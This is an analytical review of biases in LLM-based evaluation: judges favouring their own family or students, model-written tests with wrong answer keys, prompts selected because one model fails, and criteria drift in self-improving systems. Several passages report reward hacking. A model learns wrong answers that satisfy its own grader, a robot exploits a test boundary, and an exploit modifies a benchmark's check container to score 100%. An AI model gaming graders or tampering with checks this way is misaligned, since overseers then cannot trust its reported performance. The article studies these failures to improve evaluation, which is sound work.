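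Mathematics questions had the least leakage, while programming and writing had more. Among the reasons that graders gave for their verdicts, completeness was associated with less leakage than fairness. (One sentence in the paper states that objective questions suffer more, but this contradicts the results and seems to be a slip.)

Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs of answers with human verdicts. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the favoured answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after a warning to be impartial. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6, and a correction estimated from similar held-out cases lowered it to 7.3. How far these results apply to leakage is unclear, because the paper describes the pairs in two ways. In the main text, one answer comes from a student of GPT-4, but in the appendix, the other answer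 is GPT-4's own. If the appendix is correct, the 17.8 points would measure ordinary self-preference.

The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 grades, than on LMArena, where people vote. Such a small difference between two leaderboards could have many causes.

### A later test with Claude-written data

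DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for the same effect in a dental hygiene coach and did not find it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching examples. The researchers trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them and tested the trained models on the remaining 200 scenarios. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's output, the scores it gave should have risen relative to those GPT-6.1 Sol gave as the training set grew.

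Testing two students on seven measures gave 14 chances to see the predicted change. Three changes went in the predicted direction, six went in the opposite direction, and five were too uncertain to classify. No measure showed the predicted change in both students.

The study's design weakens this evidence against leakage. Claude wrote all of the coaching data at every size, so the experiment varied the amount of Claude-written data but not its share. A student may have absorbed most of Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, and the study had no comparison student trained on another model's data. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an erratic baseline, and no dental expert graded the answers. Finally, the study used direct scores, which may show less leakage than the head-to-head comparisons that Li and colleagues used.

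### Family preference on identical answers

More studies have measured family preference without manipulating the training data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) shows how easily differences in answer quality distort such measurements. Its Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, 16 points more than it gave other families' answers on average. But graders from the other three families also favored Qwen's answers, with 54.4% support, so the family preference was only 7.6 points. Yi's grader looked neutral because it gave Yi's answers 49.7%, about the same as it gave other families' answers. But the other graders gave Yi's answers 42.1%, so the preference was again 7.6 points.

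Measured this way, Gemma's preference was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. No grader judged its own text. The true effect may be larger, because 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was swapped, and the researchers counted those as ties. Text from a grader's own family was also much more predictable to the grader. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which is consistent with graders favoring familiar text, though a correlation can't establish the cause.

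The effect also appears in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. On average, graders ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. They ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did, but that average includes the grader's own answer.

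If every grader counts equally, the two averages are enough to separate a grader's preference for its own answer, *o*, from its preference for its sibling's, *s*, both relative to outsiders. The family average gives (*o* + *s*) / 2 = 1.27. One of the seven other graders is the sibling, so the first average gives *o* − *s* / 7 = 1.22. The preference is therefore about 1.4 places for the grader's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, so replacing a model with its sibling as grader would remove little of the bias. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings were more accurate.

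Other results mostly point in the same direction. In the German medical data of Philipp and colleagues, five of six graders scored a sibling's answers 4.0 to 11.5 points higher than outsiders did, while the sixth scored them 6.2 points lower. These differences are not adjusted for each grader's general leniency. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders still favoured their own families when the average score from other families' graders replaced human scores as the reference.

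None of these family studies shows that training data caused the preference, because models in the same family may also share an architecture, pretraining text and human feedback. Only the studies by Li and colleagues and by DeShong and colleagues varied the training data.

### When a predecessor grades its successor

A developer may train a new model partly on its predecessor's outputs and then use the predecessor to grade it. The leakage experiments suggest that the grades would be too high, but this is an inference. Li and colleagues measured leakage in small student models trained on 30,000 answers from a single model. None of the studies above measured it in a commercial successor, and developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to measure it.

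The effect could be smaller in practice. A successor learns from a mixture of sources, and leakage fell as the related model's share of the training data fell. A successor also learns from rewards as well as imitation, and training on preferences produced much less leakage. Larger students were somewhat less affected, with scores of 35.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and 27.9% for the 14B version. But a successor is usually in the same family as its predecessor, which is a second source of bias in its favour. Filtering out the predecessor's direct outputs might not help much, since leakage persisted through a second generation of training.

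The distortion can help or hurt a model, depending on which model it is compared with. Suppose the grader is a model's predecessor, and it overrates its own answers by 6 points, its successor's by 4 and a competitor's by none. The successor will look 2 points worse than it should compared with the predecessor, and 4 points better than it should compared with the competitor. Using an earlier model as grader, as Anthropic did until April 2026, doesn't prevent leakage if the new model has learned from the earlier one.

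A student model can also be biased toward its teacher. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained small graders on GPT-4's judgments, and the graders overrated GPT-4's answers. This happened even when the training set included only cases where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, so the graders probably picked up the preference from GPT-4's written explanations. A successor that learned to grade from its predecessor's judgments might overrate the predecessor in the same way.

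A successor trained on a model's outputs may pick up that model's mistakes as well as its preferences. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine graders mark answers to difficult questions without a reference solution. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The researchers didn't test whether training a model on another's outputs makes their errors more alike, but that seems likely.

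A developer could measure leakage by training two small versions of a successor, one with the predecessor's text and one without, and having both the predecessor and an unrelated model grade them. If adding the text raises the successor's score more when the predecessor grades than when the unrelated model does, the difference between the two increases is an estimate of leakage.

Some researchers keep the roles of teacher and grader separate. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarise and classify articles, used graders from three companies and excluded models from the teacher's and student's families. The graders compared each summary with the full article rather than the teacher's summary, since that comparison would have rewarded imitation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026),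 a GPT model and a Gemini model graded every explanation, and the lower score counted, so neither grader could raise a result alone.

Using a grader from another company has limits, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one grader for training and another for evaluation, and acknowledges that their pretraining may still overlap. On a control dataset, the correlation between the two graders' scores was only about 0.04, so the overlap alone did not make them agree. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve, so a grader from another company may offer less protection over time.

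## Benchmarks written by a model that then takes them

The graders described so far mostly worked with questions from people or established benchmarks. A model that writes its own questions can gain an advantage before anyone grades an answer. It may favour familiar topics and phrasings, and it may record one of its own mistakes as the correct answer. Two studies from 2025 measured this advantage, one in translation and the other in mathematics and multiple-choice tests. In both, having the model decide which answers are good seems to distort the results more than having it write the questions.

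### Translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests, take them and grade the results. One model writes 200 texts in a language such as Bemba, from prompts that vary the topic, length and style. All three models translate the texts into English. The model that wrote the texts then scores each translation from 1 to 6, and the researchers convert the scores into ranks.

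A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is 1, so a negative self-bias means the model does better on its own test. Averaged over four languages, Claude's rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. The last two average 1.67, so Claude's self-bias is −0.55. Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two.

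This measure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the other two tests are biased as well. Suppose three models are equally good, so unbiased tests would give each an average rank of 2. If each model averages 1.8 on its own test and 2.1 on the others, its self-bias is −0.3, although its own test improved its rank by only 0.2.

The researchers also tested writing and grading separately. In the writing test, the models still produced the texts, but the translations were scored by MetricX-QE, a program that doesn't need a reference translation. In the grading test, the models scored translations of human-written texts from the FLORES-200 collection.

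| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but any general leniency toward Gemini should largely cancel out, because the same program graded all three models' tests.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and grading it compound, but their results only partly support this. Doing both produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it produced less bias than grading alone, and Claude was the only model whose combined bias exceeded the sum of the two separate biases. This comparison is rough because the grading test used different texts. The results show that a model that writes a test shouldn't also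 grade it, but not that writing the test adds much bias when the model already grades it.

### Why translation into English is most affected

The bias almost disappeared when the models translated out of English:

| Direction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Aymara to English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| English to Bemba | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
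| English to Aymara | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the language of the source texts. All three models write varied English, but in Bemba or Aymara, where they had much less training text, each repeats a narrow set of patterns. A model may be better at translating text that contains its own patterns. To test this, the researchers used a measure of shared character sequences to compare each text with the five most similar texts by the same model and the five most similar by each of the other models. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 for similarity to one another and about 32 for similarity to the other models' texts, even though the prompts covered many topics.

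In 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's, a four-word phrase appeared at least ten times. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the whole string as "various other activities". Gemini was slightly better than the other models at cleaning up its own repetitions, but only by two to five texts per language.

Repetition in model-written texts can't be the whole explanation. Claude's texts had no such repetition and were the most varied of the three, yet Claude had the largest bias when it did both jobs. The direction of translation also mattered when people had written the source texts. When the models graded those translations, their self-biases were −0.30 to −0.44 into English and −0.11 to 0.10 out of English. One possible explanation is that a model misreads a Bemba sentence when translating it and again when grading, but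 the study didn't test this.

### More varied source texts

If repetitive texts cause some of the bias, choosing more varied ones should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 that were least like the model's other texts, the 50 most like them, and a random 50. With MetricX-QE as grader, the varied texts had significantly less bias than the repetitive ones for all three models. The improvement was smaller compared with the random set, which is closer to what a developer would normally use. The bias shrank from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.05 to slightly above zero.

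When the models also graded, only Gemini improved much over the random set, from −0.34 to −0.25. GPT-4.1 stayed at about −0.26 and Claude at about −0.6. Varied texts therefore do little about the grading, which is the larger part of the problem.

Another change is to stop asking the model for a reference translation along with each text. A model that has to supply both seems to avoid sentences it can't translate. On Gemini's Bemba texts, the average MetricX-QE error score was 2.7 when Gemini also wrote a reference and 8.5 when it didn't. Removing the references made the tests harder but didn't eliminate self-bias, which in Bemba was still −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and −0.76 for Claude.

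The revised study adds a test outside translation, in which the models wrote and graded open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots. Gemini's self-bias was close to zero in English (−0.02) and large in Bemba (−0.39). GPT-4.1's was about the same in both (−0.21 and −0.22), so a widely used language doesn't guarantee a fair test. In other cases, low self-bias may only mean the test was too easy. In Chinese-to-English translation, nearly every score was between 5.5 and 6 out of 6, which left little room for favouritism.

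Model-written tests were more reliable when the model that wrote them wasn't being tested. In Bemba, the tests written by each of the three models produced the same ranking of three open models, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.

### Three sources of bias in model-written questions

When test questions have a single right answer, unlike translations, the model that writes the test usually also writes the answer key. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied tests of this kind and traced a model's advantage on its own test to the subject matter of the questions, their language style and wrong answers in the key.

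They define self-bias by comparing a model's score on a test it wrote with its score on a similar test written by people. Because one test may be harder than the other, they first divide each score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. If a model scores 84% on its own test and the reference models average 70%, its relative score is 84 / 70 = 1.20. If it scores 66% on the human test and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. The self-bias is the difference, 0.10. A positive number means that the model does better on its own test, relative to the reference models.

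Seven models each wrote a mathematics test and a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues call language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in the broader test. Claude 3.5 Haiku's bias of 0.39 raised the mathematics average, which was 0.056 for the other six models.

The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline. A statistical check suggested that some models had trained on them, including two of the seven models for the mathematics test and four for the language understanding test. If a model has already seen a human-written test, its score on that test will be too high. This hides some of the model's advantage on its own test and makes models that haven't seen the human-written test look more biased by comparison.

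To measure the three sources separately, the researchers changed one part of the human test at a time:

| Source | What the model did | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | Reworded human questions; the human answer key stayed | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | Wrote the questions; o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Wrote an answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

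OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators in the second row because hiring people for every model would have been impractical. Two of the seven models also came from OpenAI, so some of the "domain" effect could come from errors those two share with o3-mini.

In mathematics, the three parts add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103, so they overlap or interact. Wrong labels are still the largest part, at about two thirds of the sum in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding.

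### How a wrong answer key helps its author

Suppose a model writes the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6?" There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The model doesn't subtract the 8 and puts 41 in the answer key. When it takes the test, it makes the same mistake, answers 41 and gets the point. A rival that answers 33 gets no point. The wrong key puts the rival one point behind on this question when it should be one point ahead.

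A few such mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 questions in a 100-question test. The author repeats its own mistake on 8 of these and answers the other 2 correctly, while the rival makes the same mistake as the author on 1 and answers the other 9 correctly. On the remaining 90 questions, the author gets 85 right and the rival gets 80. The rival has more correct answers, 89 to 87, but the author scores higher under the flawed key, 93 to 81.

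Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-written keys inflate scores on average. Let p<sub>i</sub>(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers independently, the chance that the two match is the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(y)² over all answers. If model j writes the key, the chance is the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(y) × p<sub>j</sub>(y). Averaged over all pairs of models, the first chance exceeds the second by half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities, which can't be negative.

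For example, if one model answers 41 with probability 0.8 and 33 with probability 0.2, it matches its own key 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. If a second model has the opposite probabilities, the first matches the second's key only 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% of the time. Neither figure depends on which answer is correct. The proof concerns the average, so an individual model can still match another model's key more often than its own. This happens when the first model's answers vary and the other model consistently gives the first model's most likely answer.

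### Combining several authors

Yuan and colleagues' correction method, also called Silencer, has several models write tests and then mixes them. It needs no human-written test, and it works in four steps:

1. Each model lists features that questions could have, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Every model sees all the lists, merges them into its own improved version and writes questions from it. This is meant to widen the range of subjects.
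2. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question, so that no test has a single author's style.
3. All the models answer each question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final key.
4. Every model takes every test, and an algorithm decides how many questions to draw from each.

The fourth step first gives all the tests equal weight and calculates each model's weighted average score. It then measures how closely the scores on each test correlate with those averages. It gives more weight to tests with a higher correlation, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the weights stop changing. If three tests end up with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and a 200-question benchmark takes 90, 80 and 30 questions from them.

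The table shows self-bias and, in brackets, the correlation between scores on the benchmark and scores on the human test. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author, no correction | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Equal mixture of tests | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
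| Weighted mixture | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing the tests, and dilution explains most of that. The researchers combined tests written by groups of three to seven models. If each group size was equally common, a model wrote about 22% of the questions in an average mixture. Cutting its advantage to 22% of its original size would reduce the mathematics figure from 0.100 to 0.022, which matches the observed result. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by combining tests from several unrelated models. The full method uses about 30% more tokens than the uncorrected one.

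Dilution still leaves each author with a small advantage on its own questions over models that wrote none. The weighting also rewards agreement, so the algorithm gives less weight to a test that ranks the models differently, even if it does so because it covers a weakness the other authors missed. If most of the authors come from one model family, the average will reflect that family's habits.

The third step raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as graded by o3-mini, so more than a tenth were still wrong. The method can reduce bias without correcting those keys, because a mistake that several models share no longer favours only one of them. That is not good enough for a safety test, because a model with the right answer still loses the point.

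### Tests with independent answer keys

If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, tests whose answer keys come from a program should be much less biased. Recent results mostly fit this prediction, but some are hard to interpret.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether models understand the rules that software uses to choose compatible versions of other software. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed a quarter of the 240 questions, and official test suites supplied the rest. The researchers discarded the models' proposed answers and kept a question only if two independently written programs gave the same answer.

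No model did significantly better on its own family's questions than on those written by the other two families. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, scoring 84.4% on its own family's questions and 74.4% on the others, but with only 60 questions from each family, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on its own family's questions, scoring 70.0% on them and 83.9% on the others.

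Gemini may have written harder questions, which would lower its score on its own questions and the other models' scores on questions they hadn't written. The data show this pattern, with all five Claude and GPT models doing somewhat better on their own family's questions. A fair comparison has to account for how hard each model's questions are for all the models, as Yuan and colleagues' relative scores do.

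*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. On a computer science test written by eight models, after faulty questions were removed, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on its own. But the whole panel of models also scored about three points lower on Claude's questions than on the other models' questions on average, so roughly a third of Claude's deficit is probably due to its questions being harder. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that harder questions can look like bias.

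*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) takes a simpler but less informative approach. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the highest score on a test written by GPT-4o, and infers that writing a test gives a model no systematic advantage on it. But the test could still have been biased toward GPT models, since Claude might have won by more on a neutral one.

The best evidence comes from *DevBench* (2026), a set of 1,800 code-completion tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks, people reviewed them, and programs checked the answers of nine newer models. A regression that adjusted for which model wrote each task and how strong each tested model was found only a small, non-significant advantage for models from the same family as the task's writer. The nine models also ranked very similarly whichever model wrote the tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91.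 These results support using an older model to write a test for its successor, provided the answers can be checked by running them. They are weaker evidence about a model that takes its own test, because none of the three models that wrote the tasks was among the nine tested.

### Questions chosen because one model fails them

Model-written tests can also disadvantage a particular model. Developers often discard questions that current models answer well, since those no longer reveal much. If they choose which questions to keep based on one model's failures, the test will make that model look worse than it is.

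Anthropic discloses such a case in the Mythos Preview system card. Its test for "input hallucinations" has two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the user asks the model to run code or query a database, but no such tool is connected. In the other, something is missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. An honest model should point this out instead of hallucinating a result. Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate on both sets. But Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and it warns that this raised the older model's rate.

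The effect can be large even if the new model is no better. Suppose a developer has 5,000 candidate prompts, and an old model, its successor and a competitor each hallucinate on 500 of them, or 10%. The developer keeps the 500 that the old model fails. The successor, which learned from similar data, fails 200 of these. The competitor's failures are unrelated to the old model's, so it fails about 50.

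| Model | All 5,000 candidates | 500 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 100% |
| Successor | 10% | 40% |
| Competitor | 10% | 10% |

The developer would seem to have cut hallucinations by more than half, even though nothing has changed. The successor would also look four times as bad as an equally reliable competitor, because it shares some of the failures that the developer selected. In practice, models don't fail the same prompt every time, so the old model's rate would fall below 100% in a new run, but it would still be too high.

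Mythos Preview's improvement may still be real. Anthropic also read transcripts and saw that earlier models frequently made up the output of tools they didn't have, while Mythos Preview consistently explained that the tool was missing. But readers can't trust the size of its lead over Opus 4.6. Its lead over other older Claude models is more informative because the selection didn't target them, though they may share some of Opus 4.6's failures.

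Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model gives the right answer 90% of the time. The model fails about 95 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It also gives the right answer to about 45 of the 50 questions with wrong keys, and the test counts those answers as failures. If the developer keeps only the failures, about a third of the new test will have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the original. A better successor would also lose points on those questions, which would hide some of its progress.

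A predecessor may therefore look too good on a test it wrote and too bad on a test whose questions were selected because it failed them. If both apply, there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The simplest remedy is to also report results on a random sample of the unselected questions. A developer can also select every prompt that either the old model or its successor fails. In the example, the two models together fail 800 different prompts, and each fails 500 of those, or 62.5%, so the false improvement disappears. The competitor would still fail only about 10%, so the selected set is still unsuitable for comparisons with other companies' models.

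*SOMA* (2026) tests how well models understand body movements in video. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the questions by filling in fixed templates, and the right and wrong answers come from existing annotations of the videos. Four models, including Gemini, then try to answer each question without seeing the video. *SOMA* removes the question if Gemini and at least one other model answer correctly. This filters out some questions whose wording gives Gemini a clue, but questions that only Gemini can guess stay in the test.

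## Systems whose grader changes along with them

A test can also change between one model and the next, as developers revise rubrics, replace questions and switch to newer graders. A system built to improve itself may make all of these changes without human involvement. Scores from before and after the changes then measure different things, which is the problem of criteria drift.

### Criteria that people revise as they grade

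The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine practitioners building checks for a language model's output. The model, GPT-3.5, was asked to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, and wrote checks for each criterion as code or grader prompts. The participants also marked some outputs as good or bad.

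The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

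Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault usually improves a test, since nobody can list every way an answer may fail before reading any. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they see common errors. Sometimes a test needs to change because it is broken. *Veritas* (2026), which studies checks written by coding agents, describes an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known programming and agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the agent could modify the container in which the official checks ran.

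The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The original rule may have been too strict, but the participants relaxed it because of what one model produced, and the change would have removed the advantage of a model that met the stricter rule. Criteria can drift toward a model's strengths this way even when careful people revise them. One test is whether the reason for a change would still hold if a different model had prompted it. The reason "readers don't mind the occasional common noun" would pass, but "the model rarely manages this" would fail because it depends on which model was tested.

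Anyone who changes a criterion also has to regrade the earlier answers, or old and new answers will be graded by different standards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

### How new weights can reverse a ranking

Drift in how a test weights different skills can change a ranking even if every answer gets the right grade. Suppose a test of medical advice measures two skills, factual accuracy and asking for missing information. Model A scores 90 on the first and 50 on the second, and model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. If the weight on accuracy drifts to 70%, A leads by 78 to 71.5.

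The lead changes when accuracy has about 55.6% of the weight. On a 100-question test divided equally between the two skills, replacing six questions about missing information with six about accuracy would be enough.

The weights can shift without anyone intending it. If A or a sibling drafts a new rubric, it might list five criteria about accuracy (A's strong point) and two about missing information. A developer who removes criteria on which graders disagree might remove mostly criteria of one kind. People who recheck the grades will find nothing wrong. They would have to compare the old and new versions of the test to notice the change.

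### Self-improving systems

Self-improving systems are convenient for studying these problems because the whole cycle of attempting, grading and revising happens within one experiment. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changes its own grader, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 studies report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

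These counts are approximate, partly because a language model did the first round of coding. A human independently coded a sample of 30 studies, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 cases where the human and the model disagreed. The review also discusses four experiments in which an independent check changes how the results look.

#### Wrong answers that satisfy the grader

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model graded its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Training raised the pass rate from 72% to 94%, but a hidden comparison with the official solutions showed that only about 20% of the answers were right, both before and after.

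A grader that became more lenient during training could have caused this inflation, but Zhou found that the original grader, frozen at the start, also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, up from 65% to 89%. The criteria had stayed the same, and the model had learned to write wrong answers that met them. Graders from other companies also accepted more of these answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared.

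A grader can inflate a model's score most on tasks the model usually fails, because there are more wrong answers to accept. If 20% of the answers are right, the score can be at most 80 points too high. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason first, accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

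For questions with a definite answer, Zhou also found an effective remedy. A grader told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. The method requires a grader that can solve the problem. In programming, the smallest grader did slightly worse with it because most of its own solutions were wrong.

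Graders made of ordinary code can fail in the same way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics system whose test used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target. The system learned to stop exactly on that boundary. It kept passing tests, but in 123 rounds it never completed the task it was meant to learn.

#### A prover with and without its own grader

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system that replaces its own grader. The system repeatedly edits the program code around a language model and searches for the versions that score best. It divides the search into periods and uses the same grader throughout each one. At the end of a period, it tests rival graders on a fixed set of examples with known labels, and replaces the current grader only if a rival beats it. The system then discards all scores that depended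 on the old grader and uses the new one to re-mark saved work when needed.

In one experiment, the system wrote proofs for olympiad mathematics problems. Human grades on existing proofs determined which grader took over, but a panel of three automated graders, including the system's own, marked the new proofs. The panel gave the system's best prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed prover 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

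These figures imply that the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9 and the human-designed prover about 4.05. Those grades may be accurate, since this grader agreed with human grades better than the other graders did. But the search had selected the system's prover using grades from the system's own graders. The panel averages have standard errors of about 0.4, so the differences could also be due to chance. Having humans grade the new proofs would be the best way to find out.

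The system's result for scientific papers is better supported. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by its best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a frozen reviewer. Without the system's own reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so most of the advantage remains. The other three reviewers all preferred the system's writer, but they accepted 5%, 40% and 86% of its papers, so its acceptance rate depends almost entirely on which reviewer is used.

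Iacob and colleagues also used changing graders to correct a bias. A reviewer from the baseline search accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. After each replacement in their own system, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still had 80% accuracy on papers with known decisions. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

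The best evidence in favour of a changing grader comes from programming, where tests that run the code determine the final score. A search that added an evolving code reviewer produced a system that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search that used only the tests. Replacing a grader during development can therefore be useful, as long as something else measures the result.

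#### One model in every role

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, carry out research tasks, compare its own results, and rewrite the instructions that tell its copies how to divide the work. The model then trained on the attempts it ranked highest, and the retrained model took over all these roles, including grader. GPT-5.5 wrote the training tasks and three held-out test tasks. On the test tasks, with outside models as judges, the retrained model's win rate against the original rose from 53.9% to 69.9% over two cycles.

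Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that GPT-5.5 both wrote these tasks and served as one of the two outside judges, and that results were flat on two benchmarks that score answers by running code. A judge's preference for its own model family probably doesn't explain the higher win rate, because both competitors are Qwen models. The overlap still matters because GPT-5.5 is unlikely to mark answers down for missing any requirement it overlooked when it wrote the task.

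The flat results don't prove that the improvement was false either. The model had trained on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, while the two benchmarks mainly test software work, so it may have improved at the research tasks without improving at software.

#### An internal checker and an official score

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separated the roles more. Kimi-K3 invents practice tasks in unfamiliar software and checks the results. Another model, GLM-5.3, does the tasks and keeps notes for later use. To reduce shared errors, the checker is meant to judge the work by inspecting the software, without seeing GLM-5.3's private reasoning or notes. The practice tasks and notes evolve, but neither model's weights change.

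The final test used existing benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the system fully completed 35 of 82 tasks after practice, up from 31, and its average score, which gives partial credit, rose by 7.0 points. On Agents' Last Exam, it fully completed 34 of 67 tasks, up from 33, and its average score rose by 1.1 points. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the internal checker also passed work that failed under the official rubric, so counting its verdicts as results would have overstated the system's performance.

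### Criteria written by models and by people

None of these four experiments isolates the effect of having a model write the criteria. A direct test would have a model and a group of experts each write a rubric for the same tasks, then have one grader apply both rubrics to answers from several model families. If answers from the model's own family scored higher, relative to those from unrelated models, under its rubric than under the experts', the criteria themselves would be biased.

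Shankar and colleagues made a more limited comparison between checks built from criteria that people had edited and checks built with SPADE, a fully automated system. On descriptions of 100 Amazon products, SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while four checks built from the human-edited criteria caught 73%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On information extracted from medical calls, both sets caught 33% of the bad outputs, but SPADE used five checks instead of three. The comparison probably favours the human-edited criteria, because the research team chose those criteria and also labelled the outputs.

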